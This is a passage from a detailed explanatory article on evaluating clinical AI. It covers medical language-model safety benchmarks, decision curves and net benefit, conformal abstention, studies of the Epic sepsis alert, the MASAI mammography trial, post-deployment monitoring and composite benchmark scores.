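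The figure for false statements comes from prompts that physicians and engineers collected because earlier models had failed on them, so it does not estimate how often a typical answer is false. An automatic detector with 82% accuracy flagged the false statements, and Pan and colleagues corrected the rates for its errors.

### When a patient's details should change the answer

Another kind of stress test changes who the patient is. MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 expert-checked questions, covers fairness, privacy, truthfulness, robustness and resistance to manipulation. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), its developers tested 16 models, including proprietary, open-source and medical ones, and all did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on these safety questions.

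The models scored lowest on race. The researchers wrote 50 questions about a patient's risk of death and 50 about future healthcare costs, then changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. A model passed a case if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the benchmark's questions did better on average than four of the models, especially on fairness and manipulation. Instructing the models to behave safely led to small and inconsistent gains.

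A correct prediction can change with the patient's identity. Women live longer than men on average, so a risk of death that differs by sex can be accurate. A difference by race is harder to defend, since it may reproduce unequal access to care. An evaluator should also repeat the unaltered question, because some answers change from one run to the next. In their bias test, Pan and colleagues accounted for this by taking the majority of five answers. Changing the patient's identity altered the majority answer in 24% of cases, while adding a sentence that invited a biased judgement, for example by citing a senior colleague's opinion, altered it in 81%. But the 24% includes cases with labels such as "unhoused patient", and a doctor might reasonably choose a different treatment for someone who has nowhere to store medicine.

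The opposite failure is a contextual error, an answer that is sound in general but wrong for the user's specialty or location. A blood glucose of 10 is moderately high in Britain, where laboratories report millimoles per litre, but life-threateningly low in the United States, where they report milligrams per decilitre. A haemoglobin of 11.2 grams per decilitre indicates anaemia in most women but is normal in late pregnancy. A model can also recommend a scan that a rural clinic cannot perform, or a drug the national regulator has not approved.

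Ordinary benchmarks miss these errors because each question has a single answer for all settings. An evaluator can write questions in pairs, placing the same case in two settings that call for different answers, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the setting would get half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Adding a third version, where the setting changes but the correct answer doesn't, catches models that change their answer at any mention of place.

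Training a model to pass one test may make it worse at the other. Some of Pan and colleagues' alterations add a sentence saying that local policy or custom favours the wrong answer, and the model must still give the right one. A model that learned to disregard every such sentence would be more robust on this test but more likely to break a hospital's legitimate rules.

The answer key for such questions has to come from people who know the setting. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of earlier stress tests, recorded whether the clinicians in each test worked in the relevant specialty. In one study of advice about acid reflux, the clinicians were not gastroenterologists.

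### Testing the work a hospital wants done

Exams also leave out most of what hospitals want language models for, such as writing notes and answering patients' messages. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) lists 121 tasks in 22 groups, which 29 clinicians from 14 specialties helped revise. Its 37 benchmarks cover every group. Twelve of the new benchmarks use real health records, and 14 of the 37 are private, which keeps their questions out of training data.

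The researchers ran nine models, among them DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores out of 1 varied more by type of work than by model:

| Type of work | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Communication with patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

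The models were weakest at calculating medical values, writing database queries and assigning billing codes, though some of the gap between types of work may come from the benchmarks' different scoring methods. Models that did well in general rankings did not always do well on medical tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile in general rankings but at the 44th in MedHELM.

The main ranking uses win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Win rates ranged from 23% to 66%, while average scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.77, so a large lead in win rate can reflect many small differences in score.

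A jury of three language models rated free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 (where 1 is perfect), slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43). A simple and much cheaper measure, similarity to a reference text, reached 0.44, so the jury's advantage was small.

Fifteen of the 22 groups have only one benchmark, so a hospital that wants a model to write discharge instructions should look at the result for that task instead of the overall ranking. Its clinicians should then mark a sample of answers that the model writes from the hospital's own records.

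## Testing whether the predictions would help patients

A prediction can help a patient only if it leads someone to act differently. The same model may be worth using to decide whom a nurse checks first, yet do harm if used to decide who gets a toxic drug. Evaluators therefore first identify the action the prediction would guide, then gather evidence, starting with the least expensive methods. They do calculations on past patients, then run the model on current patients without showing clinicians its predictions, then compare patients treated with and without it. They keep evaluating the model after a hospital adopts it.

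### Naming the action and choosing a threshold

A sepsis prediction could lead a nurse to examine the patient within half an hour or a doctor to start antibiotics, and these actions justify different numbers of false alarms. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* says that every analysis should name the decisions the model would inform, except analyses of general prognostic models that people use for a wide range of personal decisions.

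The action determines the threshold. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the outcome, and H the harm of acting on one who does not. For a patient with risk p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The threshold is the risk at which the two are equal:

pB = (1 − p)H, so H / B = p / (1 − p)

A clinician who would act at a risk of 10% therefore applies the nine-to-one weight described earlier. It is often easier to ask clinicians how many patients without sepsis they would examine to find one who has it. An answer of 19 corresponds to a threshold of 1 in 20, or 5%.

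Van Calster and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on medical grounds rather than by maximising a statistical score. A common score is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Maximising it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, staff would act at a 3% risk and accept about 32 unnecessary examinations per case of sepsis, whether or not the hospital has enough nurses to do them.

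### Net benefit

Suppose a hospital acts on every patient the model flags. Compared with acting on no one, it gains B for each true positive and loses H for each false positive, a total of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, n, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

A net benefit of 0.035 is worth as much as finding 35 cases per 1,000 patients without any false alarms.

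The confusion table in the first section had 1,000 patients, 80 true positives and 180 false positives. At a threshold of 0.2, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.035. The table below repeats the calculation at two other thresholds and adds the two strategies that need no model:

| Threshold | Unnecessary actions accepted per case | Model | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
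| 0.1 | 9 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.035 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.040 | −0.500 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these net benefits against the threshold. A model is worth considering where its curve lies above both of the others.

The same 260 patients are flagged at all three thresholds because this model gives only two risks, 0.40 and 0.05. In the last row, the model does worse than having no model, which could happen only if it were miscalibrated. If the risks were correct, at least 40% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 0.4 would have the outcome, but only 31% do. A calibrated version would give those patients a risk of 0.31, flag no one at 0.4 and have a net benefit of 0, the same as having no model.

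A fixed yes-or-no flag can be useful only when the risk threshold for acting lies between the outcome rates in unflagged and flagged patients. In this example, those rates are 2.7% (20 of 740) and 31%. If the threshold is below 2.7%, even the unflagged patients are at high enough risk to justify acting, so acting on everyone is better. If it is above 31%, even the flagged patients are not at high enough risk, so acting on no one is better.

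A model with a high AUROC may still offer only a small gain in net benefit over treating everyone. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91, but its net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.443, only slightly above the 0.428 for extensive surgery on every woman. Operating on everyone does well here because nearly half the women had cancer. The gap of 0.014 is still worthwhile, as it is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary extensive surgery without missing any more cancers. Its reciprocal, called the test tradeoff, is 69. This means the hospital would run the model on 69 women for each additional cancer found, net of false alarms, which it can compare with the cost of collecting the data.

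### Objections to decision curves

The choice of threshold is subjective because clinicians and patients weigh harms differently, so a decision curve covers a range of thresholds. If the model has the highest net benefit throughout the reasonable range, people who disagree about the threshold can still agree to use it. If the curves cross inside the range, the hospital has to settle the disagreement first. The range also has to be defensible. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* points out that nobody needs the net benefit of a cancer model at a threshold of 80%, because no reasonable person would wait for a risk that high before acting.

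Another complaint is that the formula contains no true negatives or false negatives, but Van Calster and colleagues reply that it counts both indirectly. It measures the benefit of a true positive relative to missing that patient (a false negative), and the harm of a false positive relative to correctly leaving that patient alone (a true negative).

Some statisticians want a confidence interval around every decision curve, because net benefit is estimated from a finite sample. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues reply in *Decision curve analysis* that someone who is forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the p value. This is sound if the hospital must choose today and both options cost the same. However, a hospital can often wait and collect more data, and an interval helps it judge whether waiting is worthwhile. With or without an interval,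 net benefit calculated on the patients whose data trained the model will usually be too high.

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, even though a treatment may help some of those patients more than others. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting a patient's risk from predicting how much a treatment will change it. Steroids speed recovery from shock on average, but their effect on deaths has differed between trials, and patients at high risk do not necessarily respond better. A model could rank patients perfectly by risk of death and still direct steroids to those who benefit least. When the benefit varies this much, evaluators need trial evidence about which patients respond.

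Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every flag, and that without flags they would act on every patient or none. In practice, staff already examine patients and treat many of them without a flag, which mattered a great deal for sepsis alerts.

### When the model should abstain

Some patients fall so close to the threshold, or differ so much from the training data, that the model should leave the decision to staff. Conformal prediction is one way of deciding when. It turns a predicted risk into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

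1. Take n patients with known outcomes whose data the model did not train on.
2. For each, compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose error score would be no higher than q.

If one answer remains, the model gives it. If both remain, the model abstains.

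In the table of 1,000 patients, the error score is 0.05 for the 720 true negatives, 0.40 for the 180 false positives, 0.60 for the 80 true positives and 0.95 for the 20 missed cases. In ascending order, the 901st score is 0.60, which becomes q. For a flagged patient, "outcome" would score 0.60 and "no outcome" 0.40. Neither exceeds q, so both labels stay in the set and the model abstains. For an unflagged patient, only "no outcome" stays in the set. The sets contain the true label for 980 of the 1,000 patients, above the 90% requested.

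The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average over new patients if they come from the same population as the patients used to set q. The guarantee does not apply to each individual patient or group. Here, all 20 errors are confident predictions of "no outcome" for patients who have the outcome, so coverage is 100% for patients without the outcome but only 80% for patients with it.

An evaluator can require 90% coverage among ill patients by computing a separate q for each outcome. In this example, q for the ill then rises to 0.95, and the model abstains on all 1,000 patients because both answers remain for each of them. The model doesn't have enough information to reach 90% coverage among ill patients and still be useful.

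Even the average guarantee can fail when the patient population changes. Suppose the hospital moves the model to an intensive care unit where 40% of patients have the outcome, and the model flags only 60% of those who do. Of 1,000 patients, 160 would have the outcome but receive the answer "no outcome", so coverage would be 84%. The hospital could not detect this from the software until the outcomes became known. Some shifts can be corrected for, but this requires an estimate of how the two populations differ.

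Another way to check a model's prediction is to compare it with those of other models. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which does this for a radiology tool already in use and estimates how much confidence to place in each prediction, so that a physician knows when to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct if the models share faults, as image models built on different encoders often did in the study of shared failures.

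### Rule-in, rule-out and uncertain zones

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) proposes SA-ROC, a method that divides a model's scores into three zones. The hospital sets a minimum positive predictive value for acting automatically on high scores and a minimum negative predictive value for dismissing low ones. Scores that meet neither requirement fall into a grey zone, where a person must review the case. The size of that zone measures the work left for staff.

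One study compared two AI products on 1,000 mammograms, 40% of them from women with cancer. The first product had the higher AUROC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the rule-out zone had to contain no cancers, the second product dismissed 290 mammograms and the first only 167. A screening service that wanted to save radiologists' time without missing a cancer would prefer the second product, despite its lower AUROC.

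That result is fragile because a cut-off that misses no cancers must lie below the lowest-scoring one, so one woman's mammogram determines how many others a product can dismiss. Finding no cancer in 290 dismissed mammograms is still compatible with a true cancer rate of about 1% among such mammograms. Whether the targets are strict enough also depends on prevalence. In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a negative predictive value of 99% is no safeguard, because dismissing every mammogram would achieve 99.4%.

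Predicting what happens when radiologists read only the cases the AI has not ruled in or out is also difficult. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this combination of AI and radiologists for mammography. Curves that treated the AI's and the radiologists' scores as independent did not match the radiologists' projected performance, so an evaluator has to measure how closely the scores are correlated. Where the AI was much better than the radiologists, using it to rule cases in and out could improve substantially on radiologists alone, even if no combination beat the AI alone. These projections assume that each radiologist would give a case the same score as before, but radiologists may read differently once the easy cases are removed.

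### The Epic sepsis alert

How useful a sepsis alert appears depends heavily on when the evaluator stops counting the model's predictions. A University of Michigan study published in 2021 tested the first Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, catching 843 of the sepsis cases and missing the other 1,709.

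Sepsis occurred in about 12% of the stays with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. By the rule for yes-or-no flags, using the alert could therefore be better than both examining everyone and examining no one only at thresholds between 5.4% and 12%. Even that range overstates the alert's usefulness, because staff had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis it flagged. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

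This AUROC is lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

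Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and used the highest score in each stay up to three different cut-off times. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
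|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment (orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its alerts may only have reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

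Some of the drop may instead come from differences in record length. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so their highest score was taken from only a few, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Shorter records also contain fewer test results. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore also compare patients over equal periods.

The second version did much better when Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median warning time before staff recognised sepsis ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

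Staff would still have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. The results leave out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, though early warnings are meant to help these patients too.

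### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the staff treating them cannot see its output. The evaluator fixes the model version and the threshold beforehand, stores every score with the time it appeared, and later compares the scores with what happened. This catches problems that don't show up in old data, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software two hours late. It also shows how many alerts each ward would receive. Hidden scores cannot influence staff decisions or patient outcomes.

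*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports such a trial at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. The researchers trained the second Epic model on local records, then ran it on 198,494 hospital encounters between March and August 2024.

The results depended on the definition of sepsis. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition used in training), and 0.85 under the definition used for national surveillance. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the model found 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. Of the flagged encounters, 11.4% had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

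*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also includes decision curves, which showed a benefit only at low thresholds. Those thresholds are appropriate when a false alarm does little harm, which might be true if an alert prompts a bedside check but would not be if it triggers antibiotics automatically. The researchers also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

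Three hours' warning may also be less useful than it sounds. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read cases based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the definition is met could therefore come after a doctor would have started treatment. However, written cases may make sepsis look more obvious than it is on a busy ward.

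A second silent evaluation shows that a model's measured performance can depend on whether it is evaluated per stay or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, using the version of the model without local training. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found an average AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

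The single-score method favours the model in several ways. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alerts at other times. Patients without sepsis typically left after less than five hours, so they had little time to trigger an alert. The hourly result, however, depends on the chosen time windows. Wong and colleagues and the Mass General Brigham researchers also evaluated individual scores and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 over windows of 4 to 12 hours. Both used locally trained versions, which may explain part of the difference.

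Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come shortly before sepsis. A silent trial should therefore apply the muting rules the hospital plans to use.

### Comparing patients with and without the model

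A silent trial cannot show that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. Comparing patients before and after a hospital switches on an alert is unreliable. One such study of the Epic model found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after the alert was introduced. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may also record milder cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alert prevented no deaths.

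Randomisation deals with this because chance determines who receives care with the model. The evaluator can randomise individual patients or whole wards or hospitals. If doctors see alerts for only half of their patients, they may become more watchful with the other half too, which hides some of the model's effect. Randomising wards or hospitals avoids this but requires many of them.

MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, is one of the largest randomised trials of clinical AI. Its main result was published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman has been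 told that her mammogram was clear.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had defined any ratio below 1.20 as acceptable, and the whole interval was below that limit, so the trial showed that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse. It did not show whether AI prevents interval cancers, because the interval includes 1.

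Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms, but all of them raise the measured sensitivity. Finding out whether fewer women die would take longer follow-up. The result also applies to one combination of software, cut-off and radiologists in one country, so a clinic could not rely on it to justify letting the software dismiss mammograms that nobody had read.

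A comparable trial of a sepsis alert would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9% among flagged patients. If only a quarter of the flagged patients have sepsis, the alert would have to lower their mortality by four percentage points to produce that one-point fall across the whole group. Time to antibiotics is easier to measure, but getting antibiotics sooner does not help patients who turn out not to have an infection.

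### When predictions change the outcomes

Once staff act on a model's predictions, its usual scores become hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, which can improve those scores. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with severe brain injuries, of whom 100 have a bad scan and 100 have a better one. With full treatment, 70 patients in the first group and 20 in the second die. A model that predicts a 70% risk of death for the first group and 20% for the second is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.75.

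Doctors then decide that a 70% risk of death makes treatment futile, and they withdraw it from everyone with a bad scan. All 100 die, including 30 who would have lived. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so its AUROC rises to 0.92. If the hospital retrains it on these patients, it will predict a 100% risk for anyone with a bad scan. It will be perfectly calibrated again, and withdrawing treatment will look even more justified.

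Effective use instead lowers the model's scores. In the earlier example, the model flagged 260 of 1,000 patients, including 80 expected cases. If staff give the flagged patients a treatment that prevents half of those cases, the model's positive predictive value falls from 31% to 15%, because the 40 patients whom the treatment protected now count as false alarms.

| | AUROC before use | AUROC in use | Patients with the bad outcome, before | Patients with the bad outcome, in use |
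|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment withdrawn at high risk | 0.75 | 0.92 | 90 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Preventive treatment at high risk | 0.80 | 0.72 | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |

A team that monitored only AUROC would praise the first model and might switch off the second. Retraining the second model on the new data would also be a mistake, because it would learn that the flagged patients are at low risk, and staff might then stop giving them the treatment that lowered their risk.

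Alerts can also change the labels used to evaluate them. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on whether staff order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help a patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the alerts were live at all four sites. They found no significant change from the historical rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely.

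### Monitoring after adoption

Performance can also decline for ordinary reasons, such as new equipment, new treatments or different patients. Cabitza and colleagues criticise developers for treating accuracy as a permanent property of a model, and call for continuous monitoring with a way to recalibrate. Since the usual scores react to treatment as well as to faults, a hospital should monitor several things together:

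| What to track | When it is available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and number of alerts | The same day | A broken data feed or a changed laboratory test |
| Share of alerts that staff act on, and how quickly | Within days | Alerts that staff ignore or that arrive too late |
| AUROC and calibration | Weeks or months | Drift, mixed with the effects of treatment |
| Patient outcomes against a comparison group | Months | Whether the model still helps |

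Some failures never show up in these figures. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce and Silcox call for better ways to record safety events and near misses, and for hospitals to share what they learn. For example, a nurse may notice that the model scored the wrong patient, a fault that might take months to affect the AUROC.

The most direct way to separate drift from successful treatment is to keep withholding the alert from a small, randomly chosen group of patients. Because the alert doesn't affect their outcomes, the hospital can use those outcomes both to check the model's predictions and to estimate its benefit. Withholding the alert is easiest to defend while the benefit is uncertain, and becomes much harder once staff depend on it. For that reason, Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of the sepsis model silently, so they let the new version trigger the alerts while the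 old one kept calculating scores in the background. Similarly, a hospital can run each new version silently beside the current one before switching to it.

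## Combining the tests into a decision

These tests may produce ten or more results, which rarely all agree. An evaluator can list them side by side in a profile and leave the judgement to the reader. Another option is to set a minimum standard for each test and reject any model that misses one. A third is to add the results into a composite score, usually with weights, and rank models by the total.

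These methods can favour different models:

| | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity in untreated patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.830 |
| Model D | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.820 |

Model C has the highest average, but requiring at least 0.75 on every measure rules it out. Counting sensitivity twice also puts it behind, at 0.773 against 0.815. The profile shows that model C misses 40% of untreated patients, which the average hides, but the profile does not determine which model to choose.

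### A composite score for 15 image encoders

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, compared 15 image encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They froze each encoder, trained the same simple classifier on its representations and measured four properties:

- Discrimination: AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses.
- Calibration: expected calibration error.
- Label efficiency: the share of its full AUROC that the classifier keeps, on average, when it trains on 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels.
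- Robustness: how much of its AUROC the classifier keeps when the images are blurred, noisy, cropped or otherwise degraded.

The robustness formula uses the relative fall in AUROC under each kind of damage:

robustness = 1 − (mean fall + worst fall) / 2

Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 on clean images and 0.88, 0.85 and 0.81 after three kinds of damage. The relative falls are 0.022, 0.056 and 0.100, with a mean of 0.059 and a maximum of 0.100. Robustness is 1 minus the average of the mean and maximum falls, or 1 − (0.059 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.92. For chest X-rays, the average includes a third term, the fall on X-rays from another hospital.

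The formula measures each fall in AUROC relative to the encoder's own clean AUROC, so an encoder that guessed at random would have a perfect robustness of 1. It also leaves out calibration. Damage to the skin images raised MedGemma's calibration error by 0.113, although the model still ranked the lesions well.

The researchers rescale each property to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

composite = 0.60 × dominance + 0.25 × closeness to ideal + 0.15 × worst property

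Dominance is the share of the other encoders that an encoder beats on at least one property without losing on any. Closeness to ideal is 1 minus the average squared distance from the best value on each property. Six of the 15 encoders show how the rankings differ:

| Encoder | Average AUROC (rank) | Composite (rank) | AUROC on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.909 (1) | 0.645 (3) | 0.808 |
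| MedSigLIP | 0.908 (2) | 0.701 (2) | 0.816 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.873 (3) | 0.424 (4) | 0.812 |
| PanDerm | 0.871 (4) | 0.703 (1) | 0.733 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.847 (joint 9) | 0.251 (10) | 0.803 |
| CheXzero | 0.837 (11) | 0.398 (5) | 0.788 |

AUROC and the composite rank 21 of the 105 possible pairs of encoders in opposite order. Some of these reversals come from missing data. The researchers did not test CheXzero, an encoder designed for chest X-rays, on retinal photographs, where most encoders had a high AUROC. Averaging AUROC over only the two datasets used to test all 15 encoders would move CheXzero from eleventh to sixth and remove five of its six reversals.

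PanDerm, MedSigLIP and MedGemma took the top three places in all 10,000 resamplings of the results. PanDerm came first in 66% of them and MedSigLIP in the rest, so the study identifies a leading group but no clear winner. The resampling used five random seeds, not new patients or hospitals, so it shows only that repeated runs would probably produce the same top three.

Lin and colleagues chose the weights themselves, but the choice has little effect on which encoders rank highest. They tried 1,000 other sets of weights, and the same three encoders led every time. Half of those sets changed only the weights of the four properties within the closeness term, which makes up a quarter of the composite, so they could not have changed the ranking much. The order among the three is less stable, because only 0.002 separates PanDerm from MedSigLIP.

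The choice of datasets matters more than the choice of weights. PanDerm, which was trained on skin images, ranks first overall, but six other encoders had a higher AUROC on chest X-rays. RAD-DINO, tenth overall, had the highest AUROC on chest X-rays after fine-tuning. When Lin and colleagues computed the composite from two datasets, the encoder ranked first was never the best on the third. Ordinary AUROC on chest X-rays also predicted AUROC at another hospital better than the composite did, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.53 respectively.

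A composite score also doesn't distinguish faults that a team can fix from those it can't. For example, recalibration cut the calibration error by 54 to 77% in six tests and left AUROC almost unchanged. The benchmark does not measure interpretability, performance in patient subgroups or benefit to patients. A team could use it to narrow a list of 15 encoders to a few, then test those on its own task.

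### Minimum standards that allow for uncertainty

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) proposes minimum standards for a model about to enter a silent trial. Each main measure has a limit and a 95% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is beyond it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, which prevents a hospital from treating a small test as a pass.

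Bellibatlu applied the standards to a model with an AUROC of 0.961, using 2,000 test patients:

| Dimension | What it measures | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that change after small changes to the input | 5% | 6.4% (5.8–7.0%) | Fail |
| Inclusivity | Gap between the highest and lowest subgroup AUROC | 0.05 | 0.059 (0.042–0.066) | Inconclusive |
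| Sensitivity | Most decisions changed by moving the threshold | 10% | 19.9% (18.3–21.7%) | Fail |
| Equity | Correlation between risk and medical need | At least 0.70 | 0.60 or 0.73, depending on how need is measured | No verdict |
| Deployability | Time to score all the patients | 500 ms | 1.4 ms | Pass |

A program generated the artificial patients and calculated each outcome from facts the model also received, plus some noise, so the high AUROC resulted from how the data were made. The result does not show how often real clinical models with a high AUROC would fail these tests.

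The reliability test is the most informative of the five. Bellibatlu added small random errors to the inputs or raised every age by 5 or 6%. This changed 6.4% of the first model's decisions, but only 2.7% of a logistic regression's and 1.9% of a random forest's, although all three had almost the same AUROC. Only the first model exceeded the 5% limit. But Bellibatlu acknowledges that no study links this limit to patient harm, and all three models would pass with a limit of 10%.

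The "sensitivity" failure is weaker evidence about safety. The test moves the threshold from 0.5 to values between 0.1 and 0.9, and a model fails if any move changes more than 10% of decisions. A perfectly calibrated model that gave a quarter of patients a risk of 0.40 would fail, while an overconfident model that gave every patient a risk close to 0 or 1 could pass. In the demonstration, moving the threshold by 0.05 changed no more than 2% of decisions.

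The inclusivity gap is also hard to interpret. AUROC was lowest among patients aged 75 and over, but age was the model's strongest predictor, and it is less useful for telling patients apart when they are all old. Bellibatlu calls the result inconclusive in the text but marks it as a failure in a figure and a table.

Bellibatlu also used three real datasets, and the verdicts differed between them. On data from a 2024 US health survey, a heart disease model passed on reliability but had a subgroup gap of 0.33. The comparison included groups of about 14 and 26 test patients, although the framework's own rules exclude groups smaller than 30. When many small groups are compared, the gap between the best and worst can be large by chance.

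Each added standard makes a clear pass less likely. Suppose a good model meets eight standards, and each test has an 80% chance of confirming it. If the tests are independent, the model has only a 17% chance of passing all eight. A hospital should therefore make only a few standards binding and calculate beforehand how many patients each test needs.

### What a score for interpretability means

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, September 2026) ranks 45 pretrained models for data in rows and columns. Each model gets 25 scores in areas such as interpretability, privacy and fairness. Every score starts at 10 and loses a point for each relevant design property that the published literature does not support. The researchers did not run the models on patient data.

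Four of the scores concern interpretability, and all four depend only on whether the model offers a recognised explanation tool. A model with such a tool gets 10 on all four, while a model without one gets 9 on all four and so still scores 90% for interpretability. One of the four is supposed to measure whether similar patients get similar explanations, but it was assigned without comparing any explanations.

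Of the eight highest-ranked models, only SAINT received full marks, because its developers describe its attention mechanism as interpretable. But attention can be a poor guide to what a model uses, as the tests of MedGemma's heatmaps showed.

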